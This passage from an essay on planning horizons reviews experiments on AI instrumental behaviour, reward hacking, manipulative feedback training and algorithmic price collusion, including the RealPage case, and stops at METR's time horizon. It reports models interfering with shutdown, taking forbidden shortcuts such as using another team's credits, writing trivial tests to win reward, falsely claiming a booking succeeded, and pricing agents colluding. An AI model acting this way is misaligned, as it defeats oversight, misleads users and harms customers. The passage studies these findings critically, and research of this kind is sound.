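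They also doubt that testing can solve the problem. A sufficiently capable agent might behave well whenever there was a chance it was being tested, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to take control would be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

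The example of the hub and the corridor supports the direction of Cohen and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't show how long a planning horizon is too long. Regulators would also need a way to recognise long-term planning in language-model agents, which have no discount factor to inspect. And because Cohen and colleagues expect tests to miss the danger, their proposed ban rests unusually heavily on theory. That is defensible as a precaution against an irreversible loss, but someone persuaded by Thorstad would want better grounds for expecting the loss.

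### Tests on language models

Researchers have looked for instrumental goals in existing models in several experiments. In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues told models to solve a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. Some models interfered with the shutdown, in some runs even when explicitly told to allow it. A follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda indicated that ambiguous instructions explained much of this behaviour.

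*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a general criticism of such work. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Enthusiasm for the ape research faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs.

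Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on AI: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and words such as "pretending" that assume a humanlike mind. In some experiments, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then counted it as scheming when it did something unethical to do so. The setting can also make an ordinary result sound sinister. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down may be doing much the same as a model that is told to recommend one dessert and wavers after learning that another is better.

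A researcher might answer that a single example proves a dangerous behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk. But an anecdote can't show how often the behaviour occurs or what causes it, and both matter for a claim about what agents tend to do.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, addressed many of these criticisms. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. The researchers wrote eight versions of each task, most with rules prohibiting the shortcut, and ran each version three times per model. They judged what the model had done from the final state of the files and tools. Of 1,680 runs, 86 (5.1 per cent) showed instrumental behaviour, a label that also covers related shortcuts outside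 the classic list. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none.

| Change to the task | Change in the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The official procedure can't succeed | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The instructions call success critical | 0.0 |
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful | −7.6 |

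The last row is the most relevant to the theory. Models took a permitted shortcut less often when it no longer helped with the task, which suggests they took it partly because it was useful. The effect of a blocked procedure suggests a more ordinary explanation than ambition. In one such run, GLM-5.1 covered a budget shortfall with 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up on blocked tasks, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They took it in 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy, and in 4 of 18 when the researchers instead gave them an approved way to report the problem.

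In most of the cases Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited, the model had opened the relevant rules before it acted, so a model's good answers about ethics don't guarantee good conduct. They found no direct evidence, however, of coherent planning against users' interests. A rate from seven artificial tasks can't be used to estimate how often agents acquire resources on real systems, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

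In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. They tested one openly available model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. Each time, it answered the same 76 questions from InstrumentalEval, which covers themes such as avoiding shutdown and deception, and a second AI model judged the answers. The share of answers showing instrumental reasoning was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned to imitate example answers and 38.2 per cent after it had learned from comparisons between answers. During the reinforcement learning that followed, on problems with checkable solutions such as mathematics and code, the share reached 46.1 per cent early on and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In a larger model of the same family, it fell from 35.5 per cent after the imitation stage to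 22.4 per cent at the end of training.

The early peak is the less reliable part of this result. When a different AI model judged the same answers, its judgements matched the original ones on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, close to what chance would produce, but on 88 per cent at the end. Some of the questions are also leading. In one, the model is the organiser of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and has to say whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches". The limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer could also have affected the later figures, because if the model's reasoning grew longer during training, some answers may have been cut off before they reached a plan.

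The fall is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for correct maths answers gives it little direct reason to gather resources or protect itself, so the theory wouldn't clearly predict a rise. The office tasks were also short, and neither experiment varied how far ahead the models planned, so neither tested the prediction that planning further ahead leads to more resource-gathering.

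## Experiments that change how far ahead a system optimises

Researchers can test whether looking further ahead leads a system to change its surroundings by keeping the system and task fixed and varying only the training horizon, which is the number of later steps whose reward counts when training gives credit for an action. Economists have also varied the discount factor in studies of pricing. Outside that field, three experiments come close to this design, one with a simple game, one with simulated users of a recommender, and one with a language model that writes code. All three test for environment shaping or reward hacking, but none tests for resource-gathering.

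### A learner that plays against its own past

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future inputs, as a news recommender does if it alters what its users like to read. The paper calls an incentive to do this "hidden" if the algorithm never learns to act on it, for example because its training rewards only the current click.

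Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner's opponent is itself, one round earlier. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it trades a loss now for a gain later, as in the corridor example. With discount factor γ, cooperating is worth γ − 0.5, so a learner that maximises discounted reward should cooperate if γ is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. Cooperation here stands for any investment in changing one's future circumstances, and doesn't imply good behaviour. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a learner that cooperated was doing something they had tried to rule out.

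With ordinary training, learners almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which tunes machine-learning systems by training many learners side by side and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained to maximise only its immediate reward. But a learner that always cooperates earns 0 a round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the copying tended to spread cooperation. In large populations, learners often cooperated more than they defected, although nobody had changed the rewards or the discount factor.

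Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer loop that maximised total reward over a set number of rounds. Cooperation then appeared only if the total covered more than one round, which is good evidence that the horizon mattered.

Population-based training still produced some cooperation when it selected learners after every round. The likely reason is that a learner cooperating now probably cooperated last round too and is collecting the benefit, so selection credits the present action with the effect of the previous one. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, can misassign credit in the same way with no outer loop. In three of five runs with a discount factor (γ) of 0, a Q-learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

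Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game every round. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage over that learner. This cut cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent with ten learners and selection after every round.

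### Recommenders that change their users

The remedy failed in a more elaborate simulation. Krueger and colleagues modelled a news site on which showing an article always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less. Selection among 20 learners made the recommender predict clicks accurately sooner, and its users' interests drifted further. A better predictor might cause more drift however far ahead it optimises, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Selection still brought more drift above 60 per cent accuracy, but less below it. Apparently only fairly capable learners could exploit the opportunity to shift users' interests.

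In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-run engagement. They represented each simulated user's taste as an angle, with most users starting near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes were near either of two other angles chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

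Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items by users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They then retrained both recommenders to maximise all three scores.

| Items scored by | Short horizon, engagement only | Long horizon, engagement only | Short horizon, all three scores | Long horizon, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
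| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

When engagement was the only aim, the long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its sum was 35 per cent lower. It had shifted users towards tastes that were easier to serve, and the items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less.

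The last two columns complicate the case against long horizons, because the recommender with the longer horizon was better at avoiding shifts in taste once the objective penalised them. This is partly expected, since the sum in the bottom row is also the objective these recommenders were optimising. Still, the result suggests that a longer horizon mostly makes a system better at whatever its objective rewards, which can include leaving people's tastes alone.

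Neither simulation can show how large the effect is among real people. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users' interests into their simulated news site, and Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which the long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive. The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' study also follow a model from economics in which people drift toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. If real tastes are harder to change, a recommender would gain less from trying to shift them.

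### A language model that writes its own tests

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to language models in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They studied multi-step reward hacking, in which a model needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Their training method credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

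In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output, and then wrote a program. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's tests it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training ten times with each method.

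Both methods used identical rewards. Let $T$ be the score for the tests, which had a weight of 0.1, and $C$ the reward for the program. Leaving aside small formatting terms and any discounting, training gave the first step this credit:

$$\text{ordinary training: } 0.1\,T + C \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } 0.1\,T$$

Ten easy tests can be as valid and correct as ten demanding ones, so $T$ need not fall when the model writes easy tests. But easy tests raise $C$, and only ordinary training rewards the test-writing step for that increase.

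After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs than at the start. By about 500, the ordinary version was cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth a reward of 0.016. Later in training, it switched to programs that returned a fixed value. The MONA version sorted the list. The ordinary version earned more of the measured reward, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the model had not written.

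This is strong evidence of causation within the experiment, because the model, problems and rewards were the same and the only deliberate change was whether later reward counted toward the earlier step. Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that both versions tried the cheating strategy during training, so MONA didn't avoid it merely by failing to discover it.

Two features of the experiment limit how far the result generalises. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways. The "long" horizon was also only two steps. They tested longer horizons in a small grid puzzle, where cheating became more common as the horizon grew, and a cheat that took more steps to set up appeared only at longer horizons. A third environment, again with a language model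 and two steps, showed the same difference between the two methods.

### The price of a short horizon

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training. In the programming experiment this did no harm, because the extra reward came from cheating. MONA is at a real disadvantage when a strategy is good but the overseer can't see why. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. MONA would probably never have learned the move, because no overseer would have approved it.

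Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses nothing if the overseer's approval perfectly reflects the value of the best strategy, though an overseer who knew that much would have little need for the system's help. If an expert gives the approval, MONA does at least as well as a perfect imitation of that expert. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

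The source of approval also matters. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The cheating came back because the model learned to influence the copy. An overseer must therefore judge a plan before seeing its results, even though looking at the results is the most obvious way to find out whether it worked.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. In data released with the original work on the grid puzzle, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced perfect approval with a program that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for perfect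 approval. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that rarely achieves anything has little chance to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with a realistic overseer.

A deeper objection is that training over a short horizon may still produce a system that plans far ahead. Language models learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this objection and trace it to a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. MONA removes one reason for a model to set up a later cheat, but the model could have picked up others elsewhere in its training.

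### Training on user approval

Some harmful behaviour can emerge even when a system optimises over a very short horizon. Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of at most two turns (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The model learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to tell users that it had booked their ticket when the booking tool had failed. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with most others.

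The harm in these cases falls outside the period that training takes into account. A user may be pleased with the booking today and find out at the airport that there is no ticket. Short-sighted optimisation can therefore cause delayed harm because it doesn't account for what happens later. Limiting the horizon doesn't help, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent a model from flattering users in a single reply.

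The worry is no longer limited to simulations. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for people's well-being, cites updates that OpenAI withdrew because they had made its models too flattering. It attributes such flattery to optimising for short-term approval.

But approval may not be the main source of the flattery in today's models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, at each stage of training in three openly documented model families, using three tests that gave nine comparisons. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would have after training on people's preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one family, OLMo 3,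 agreement with users' opinions rose only from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent in that stage, then to 93.5 per cent after further training on problems with checkable answers.

These findings are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues, who deliberately trained models on ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. But they mean that a model's flattery is poor evidence of how approval training changed it.

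### From two steps to thousands

Commercial agents may take thousands of steps to finish a task. If a developer rewards only the finished result, training can credit that result to every earlier step, which makes the optimisation horizon as long as the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies rewarding only the result as a cause of shortcuts in long tasks, because nothing constrains the intermediate steps. There is little controlled evidence on this. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that cheating may become more pronounced when a model can reach it through a series of actions, but leaves the question to future work.

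Training on a three-day task also gives an agent no direct incentive to optimise for the fourth day, whereas many of the harms attributed to far-sighted systems would take months or years. The outer loop in the prisoner's dilemma suggests one way a system could still come to optimise further ahead. Suppose a company trains several versions of an assistant on single conversations and keeps the version whose customers renew most often after a year. The company is then selecting for effects that last a year, whatever horizon it used in training.

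The effect would probably be weaker than in the game, where cooperation spread most easily with large populations and frequent selection. A company compares few versions, and a year is a long time between selections. The company could test for the effect by selecting one assistant on first-week ratings and another on yearly renewals, then measuring how much each had changed its customers' habits.

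## Pricing algorithms and rent-setting software

Pricing software can be used to compare harm that depends on looking ahead with similar harm that doesn't. Some software keeps prices high because a cut today would reduce profit later, while other software would keep them high even if it ignored future profit. Customers overpay in both cases, usually by a small amount each time.

Economists call the first pattern collusion. Sellers keep prices above the competitive level because any seller that cut its price would lose from the others' retaliation. Collusion is tacit when the sellers never communicate about it. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that most competition laws target communication between sellers, so a firm that independently adopts pricing software usually breaks no law, even if prices rise.

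### Why collusion takes patience

Suppose two petrol stations each earn €130 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €170 that day. The other then returns to the competitive price for good, and both earn €100 a day. Undercutting therefore gains the first station €40 once and loses it €30 on every later day.

With a discount factor γ, keeping the high price is worth 130/(1 − γ), and undercutting is worth 170 + 100γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that keeping the high price is at least as good when

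$$130 \ge 170(1-\gamma)+100\gamma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma \ge \frac{40}{70} \approx 0.57.$$

In general, if $\pi_D$ is the profit from undercutting, $\pi_C$ the collusive profit and $\pi_N$ the competitive profit, the condition is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N}.$$

At a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the later losses are worth €30 today, so the station undercuts, but at γ = 0.9 they are worth €270, so it does not.

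Planning far ahead makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both stations already charge the competitive price, neither gains by raising its price alone, however far ahead it plans.

The discount factor applies to each round of pricing, so the patience required depends on how often prices change. Even a seller impatient enough to value a euro next year at only ten cents has a daily discount factor of $0.1^{1/365} \approx 0.994$, far above the threshold, if it can change its price every day. Collusion may therefore require looking only a few days or even hours ahead. Clark and Ershov add that fast reactions shorten the time a seller can profit from undercutting. Software could make collusion easier by reacting faster than a human manager, without planning any further ahead.

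### Learning algorithms that punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs could learn to collude without instructions to do so and without communicating. Two simulated firms used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that also produced unintended cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Every round, each program chose one of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. Their stored price history covered only the previous round. They chose at random at first and experimented less over time.

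Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain, where 0 per cent means competitive profits and 100 per cent means the profits of a monopolist who owns all the firms. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. In their main experiment it was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to find a better strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time and reduced the cheating firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average. This punishment is much milder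 than the permanent one in the petrol-station example, but it was enough to deter undercutting.

Lowering the discount factor from 0.95, its value in the main experiment, tested the effect of a shorter planning horizon. The profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent at a discount factor of 0.35. Even the remaining 16 per cent means little, because restricting the programs to 15 prices could by itself produce a gain of about 12 per cent. The fall is also roughly where theory predicts. On a scale where the competitive profit in this market is 22.3 and the monopoly profit is 33.8, the best one-round price cut earns about 41.2, so the threshold discount factor for sustaining monopoly prices is 7.4/18.9, or about 0.39.

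This is good evidence that the programs' high prices depended on looking ahead. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish rivals, also earned only modest gains, and this supports the same conclusion. But varying the discount factor doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of looking ahead, because it also changes how fast a Q-learner updates its estimates. Calvano and colleagues think this explains why the gain rose slightly again when the discount factor fell below 0.35.

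The main criticism is that the programs learn far too slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at one price change every five minutes. However, prices started to rise much earlier, and firms could train their programs in simulations first. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance therefore helps, but each new pair has to learn to coordinate again. Real competitors may also use different kinds of software, which could make coordination harder.

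### Language-model pricing agents

Language models do not need the long training period because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and wrote notes for its next decision. The instructions never mentioned collusion.

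Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two wordings. One restated that profit was the goal, and the other said that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A repeat of the experiment in February 2026, using the first wording and GPT-5.2, produced an average profit of 27.2, a gain of about 43 per cent on Calvano and colleagues' measure.

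When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. The agents' written expectations about retaliation therefore had some effect on their prices.

The evidence that the agents retaliated is weaker. With the wording that led to higher prices, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent in the agent's next price. With the other wording, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Responses that small probably wouldn't make undercutting unprofitable. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different wordings, the one with the lower prices earned more. The agents may therefore have kept prices high more to avoid a price war than because rivals punished price cuts. Calvano and colleagues,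 by contrast, observed punishment directly by forcing price cuts.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by rewriting the instructions to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original instructions. The agents' notes mentioned price wars more often, possibly because talk of discounting the future drew attention to the future.

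This result doesn't refute the theory. Any discount factor below 1 satisfies the new instruction, and the threshold for collusion in this market is only about 0.39, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 could follow the instruction and still collude. The experiment suggests that a sentence in the instructions is an unreliable way to shorten a language model's planning horizon. It didn't test whether a truly short-sighted language model would price competitively.

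Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they studied only one length of time, but related behaviour has appeared in other settings. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. In business simulations, agents that could exchange messages have explicitly agreed on prices.

### High prices without foresight

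Pricing software can also keep prices high without planning ahead, for example by reacting quickly to rivals under a fixed rule. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model online retailers that change prices at different speeds and respond automatically to rivals. In this model, simple algorithms can raise prices even when the firms compete. Suppose a fast seller's program, which could be a single line of code, always matches a slow seller's price. The slow seller then has little reason to cut its price, because it would win few customers.

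Pricing programs can also arrive at high prices by misjudging demand. If two sellers' programs ignore competitors and happen to raise their prices at the same time, few customers leave, because the alternative has become more expensive too. Each program then underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. Calvano and colleagues discuss research on this "collusion by mistake". They also discuss a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners chose how much to produce. Short-sighted learners with no memory restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did, which pushed prices higher.

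A third way is for both petrol stations to use the same pricing program. If the program sets both prices to maximise their combined profit, it chooses the high price, which earns €260 a day, over the competitive price, which earns €200. It doesn't need to plan ahead to do this, so it makes the same choice even with γ = 0. The stations must still follow its recommendations.

Capping the discount factor might let a regulator stop Calvano and colleagues' programs from colluding, but it would not affect the matching rule or the shared adviser. Banning explicit retaliation might not be enough either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level even if neither seller's program contains a threat to punish the other.

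### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a draft also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied prices at every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted sharply within four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the middle of 2017.

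Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, reasoning that head offices help pay for it. This removes the influence of local managers, but a brand that changed its pricing policy while its stations were adopting the software could still distort the result.

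Margins, meaning the difference between the retail and wholesale price, rose by about 9 per cent on average after stations adopted the software. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent, if both did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since better forecasts of demand should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. For a driver who fills a 50-litre tank every week, 3.2 cents a litre comes to about €83 a year.

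The estimates changed as the work developed. An early working paper by Assad and co-authors reported a smaller increase for areas where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. Clark and Ershov later summarised a revised version that used four markers of adoption, and Ershov gave another figure in a talk hosted by MSI (2024).

| Version | Stations classed as adopters | Average rise in margins | Rise where all stations adopted |
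|---|---|---|---|
| Early working paper | – | 9% | 28% |
| 2021 draft | About 30% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 summary | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% |
| 2024 talk | – | – | 30% |

In the first two versions, the last figure is for areas with two stations, while in the other two it also includes areas with three. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the pattern has persisted. In the published paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still found that margins in small markets rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing.

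In the 2021 draft, the harm was also delayed, since margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in an area had adopted the software. Stations in these areas also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues interpret this as the software gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

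The delay is better evidence of learning than the high margins are, because a fixed matching rule should have had most of its effect sooner. But we can't tell from the delay how far ahead the software looked. Alternatively, station managers might have taken a year to notice that rivals now matched every cut. Because most stations adopted the software in mid-2017, the data, which end in December 2018, typically cover only about six months of higher margins. Nobody outside the firms knows which programs the stations used or whether competitors bought the same one. That matters because programs that learn separately would require different remedies from a program that shares information between competitors.

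### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, an American software company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. In an August 2024 lawsuit, the US Justice Department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information, including the rents their tenants actually paid, and that its programs used the pooled information to recommend rents to each of them. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the government alleged that RealPage made accepting easier, for example with a setting that accepted recommendations automatically.

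Clark and Ershov describe such arrangements as "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a third party without talking to one another. The alleged arrangement closely resembles the one in the petrol-station example, where the stations shared an adviser.

Estimates of the effect on rents differ widely. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more than others when demand was strong and lowered them more when it was weak, a pattern that better forecasting would produce. But they also found signs of coordination, and estimated that the coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected home. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average increase at $70 a month for tenants in buildings that used such software, or $3.8 billion nationwide in 2023.

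Nobody can observe what the same homes would have cost without the software, so both figures depend on economic models and on assumptions about how closely landlords coordinated. RealPage objected that landlords made their own decisions and that its software sometimes recommended lower rents. Even if both points are true, average rents could still have risen. Landlords might accept only some recommendations, and reductions in weak markets might not offset increases in strong ones. The objections therefore give more reason to doubt the exact figures than to conclude that the software had no effect.

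The courts haven't resolved the question either. In July 2026 the tenants' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced proposed settlements worth $359.9 million. These cover tenants who rented from landlords using RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, and the court did not rule on who was right. It has since approved the agreement, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The sum is less than a tenth of the White House estimate for 2023 alone, but settlements are a poor measure of harm because they also reflect the risk and cost of a trial.

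State and local governments have reached their own settlements. Two landlords in Washington, D.C., agreed to pay $1.4 million and change how they set rents (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). Two more later agreed to pay $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

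RealPage reached a proposed settlement with the Justice Department in November 2025. Under its terms, the software cannot use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and any such data used to train its models must be at least a year old. In October 2025, New York passed a law against software that coordinates rents between landlords, and California passed a broader law on pricing algorithms that competitors share.

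### Planning, shared data or landlords' conduct?

If the allegations against RealPage are right, rents were high mainly because the company pooled competing landlords' private data and the landlords were willing to follow its software's recommendations. The case didn't depend on the software planning ahead, since a program that has many competitors' private rents and occupancy rates could recommend high rents using only the current month's data. This fits the sociotechnical account better than an explanation based on far-sighted optimisation.

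Even if the software did not plan ahead, landlords could have supplied the long-term thinking that collusion requires. A landlord who charges a high recommended rent risks leaving flats empty while a neighbour fills theirs. Taking that risk makes more sense if the landlord expects others to keep following similar recommendations month after month.

The Justice Department's remedy reflects this diagnosis, since it restricts the data the software can use but not how far ahead it can plan. The remedy would not affect Calvano and colleagues' programs, which needed only competitors' past public prices. It also provides a way to test the diagnosis. If rents in RealPage's buildings fall relative to similar buildings once the software loses access to competitors' recent data, pooling that data was probably an important cause of the harm. If they don't, landlords may have found another way to coordinate,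 or the software may have raised rents less than the government claimed.

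## Failure rates in long tasks, and why they do not measure harm

In the pricing experiments, the programs would have cost customers money by working well. Agents built on language models are better known for making a mistake somewhere in a long task and never finishing it. A lower failure rate does not show that an agent is safer, but the two problems are easy to confuse because writers on agents use the word "compounding" for both.

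### How errors compound

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance of a flawless run is then

$$P(\text{no mistakes}) = p^n.$$

An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and a 37 per cent chance of completing 100. If it gets 99.9 per cent of steps right, it has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 693, so a small gain in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

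The formula counts every mistake as a failed run, but an agent that notices a mistake can often fix it. If the agent with 99 per cent accuracy repaired nine out of ten mistakes before they mattered, only one step in a thousand would ruin the run. It would then have an even chance of finishing about 693 steps, although it still made mistakes at the same rate.

Mistakes may also come in clusters. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of a hundred and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent per step, but its chance of finishing a run without a mistake is 99 per cent, however long the run is. We therefore can't predict how an agent will do on a long task from its average error rate alone.

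### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled people to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed in half of its attempts.

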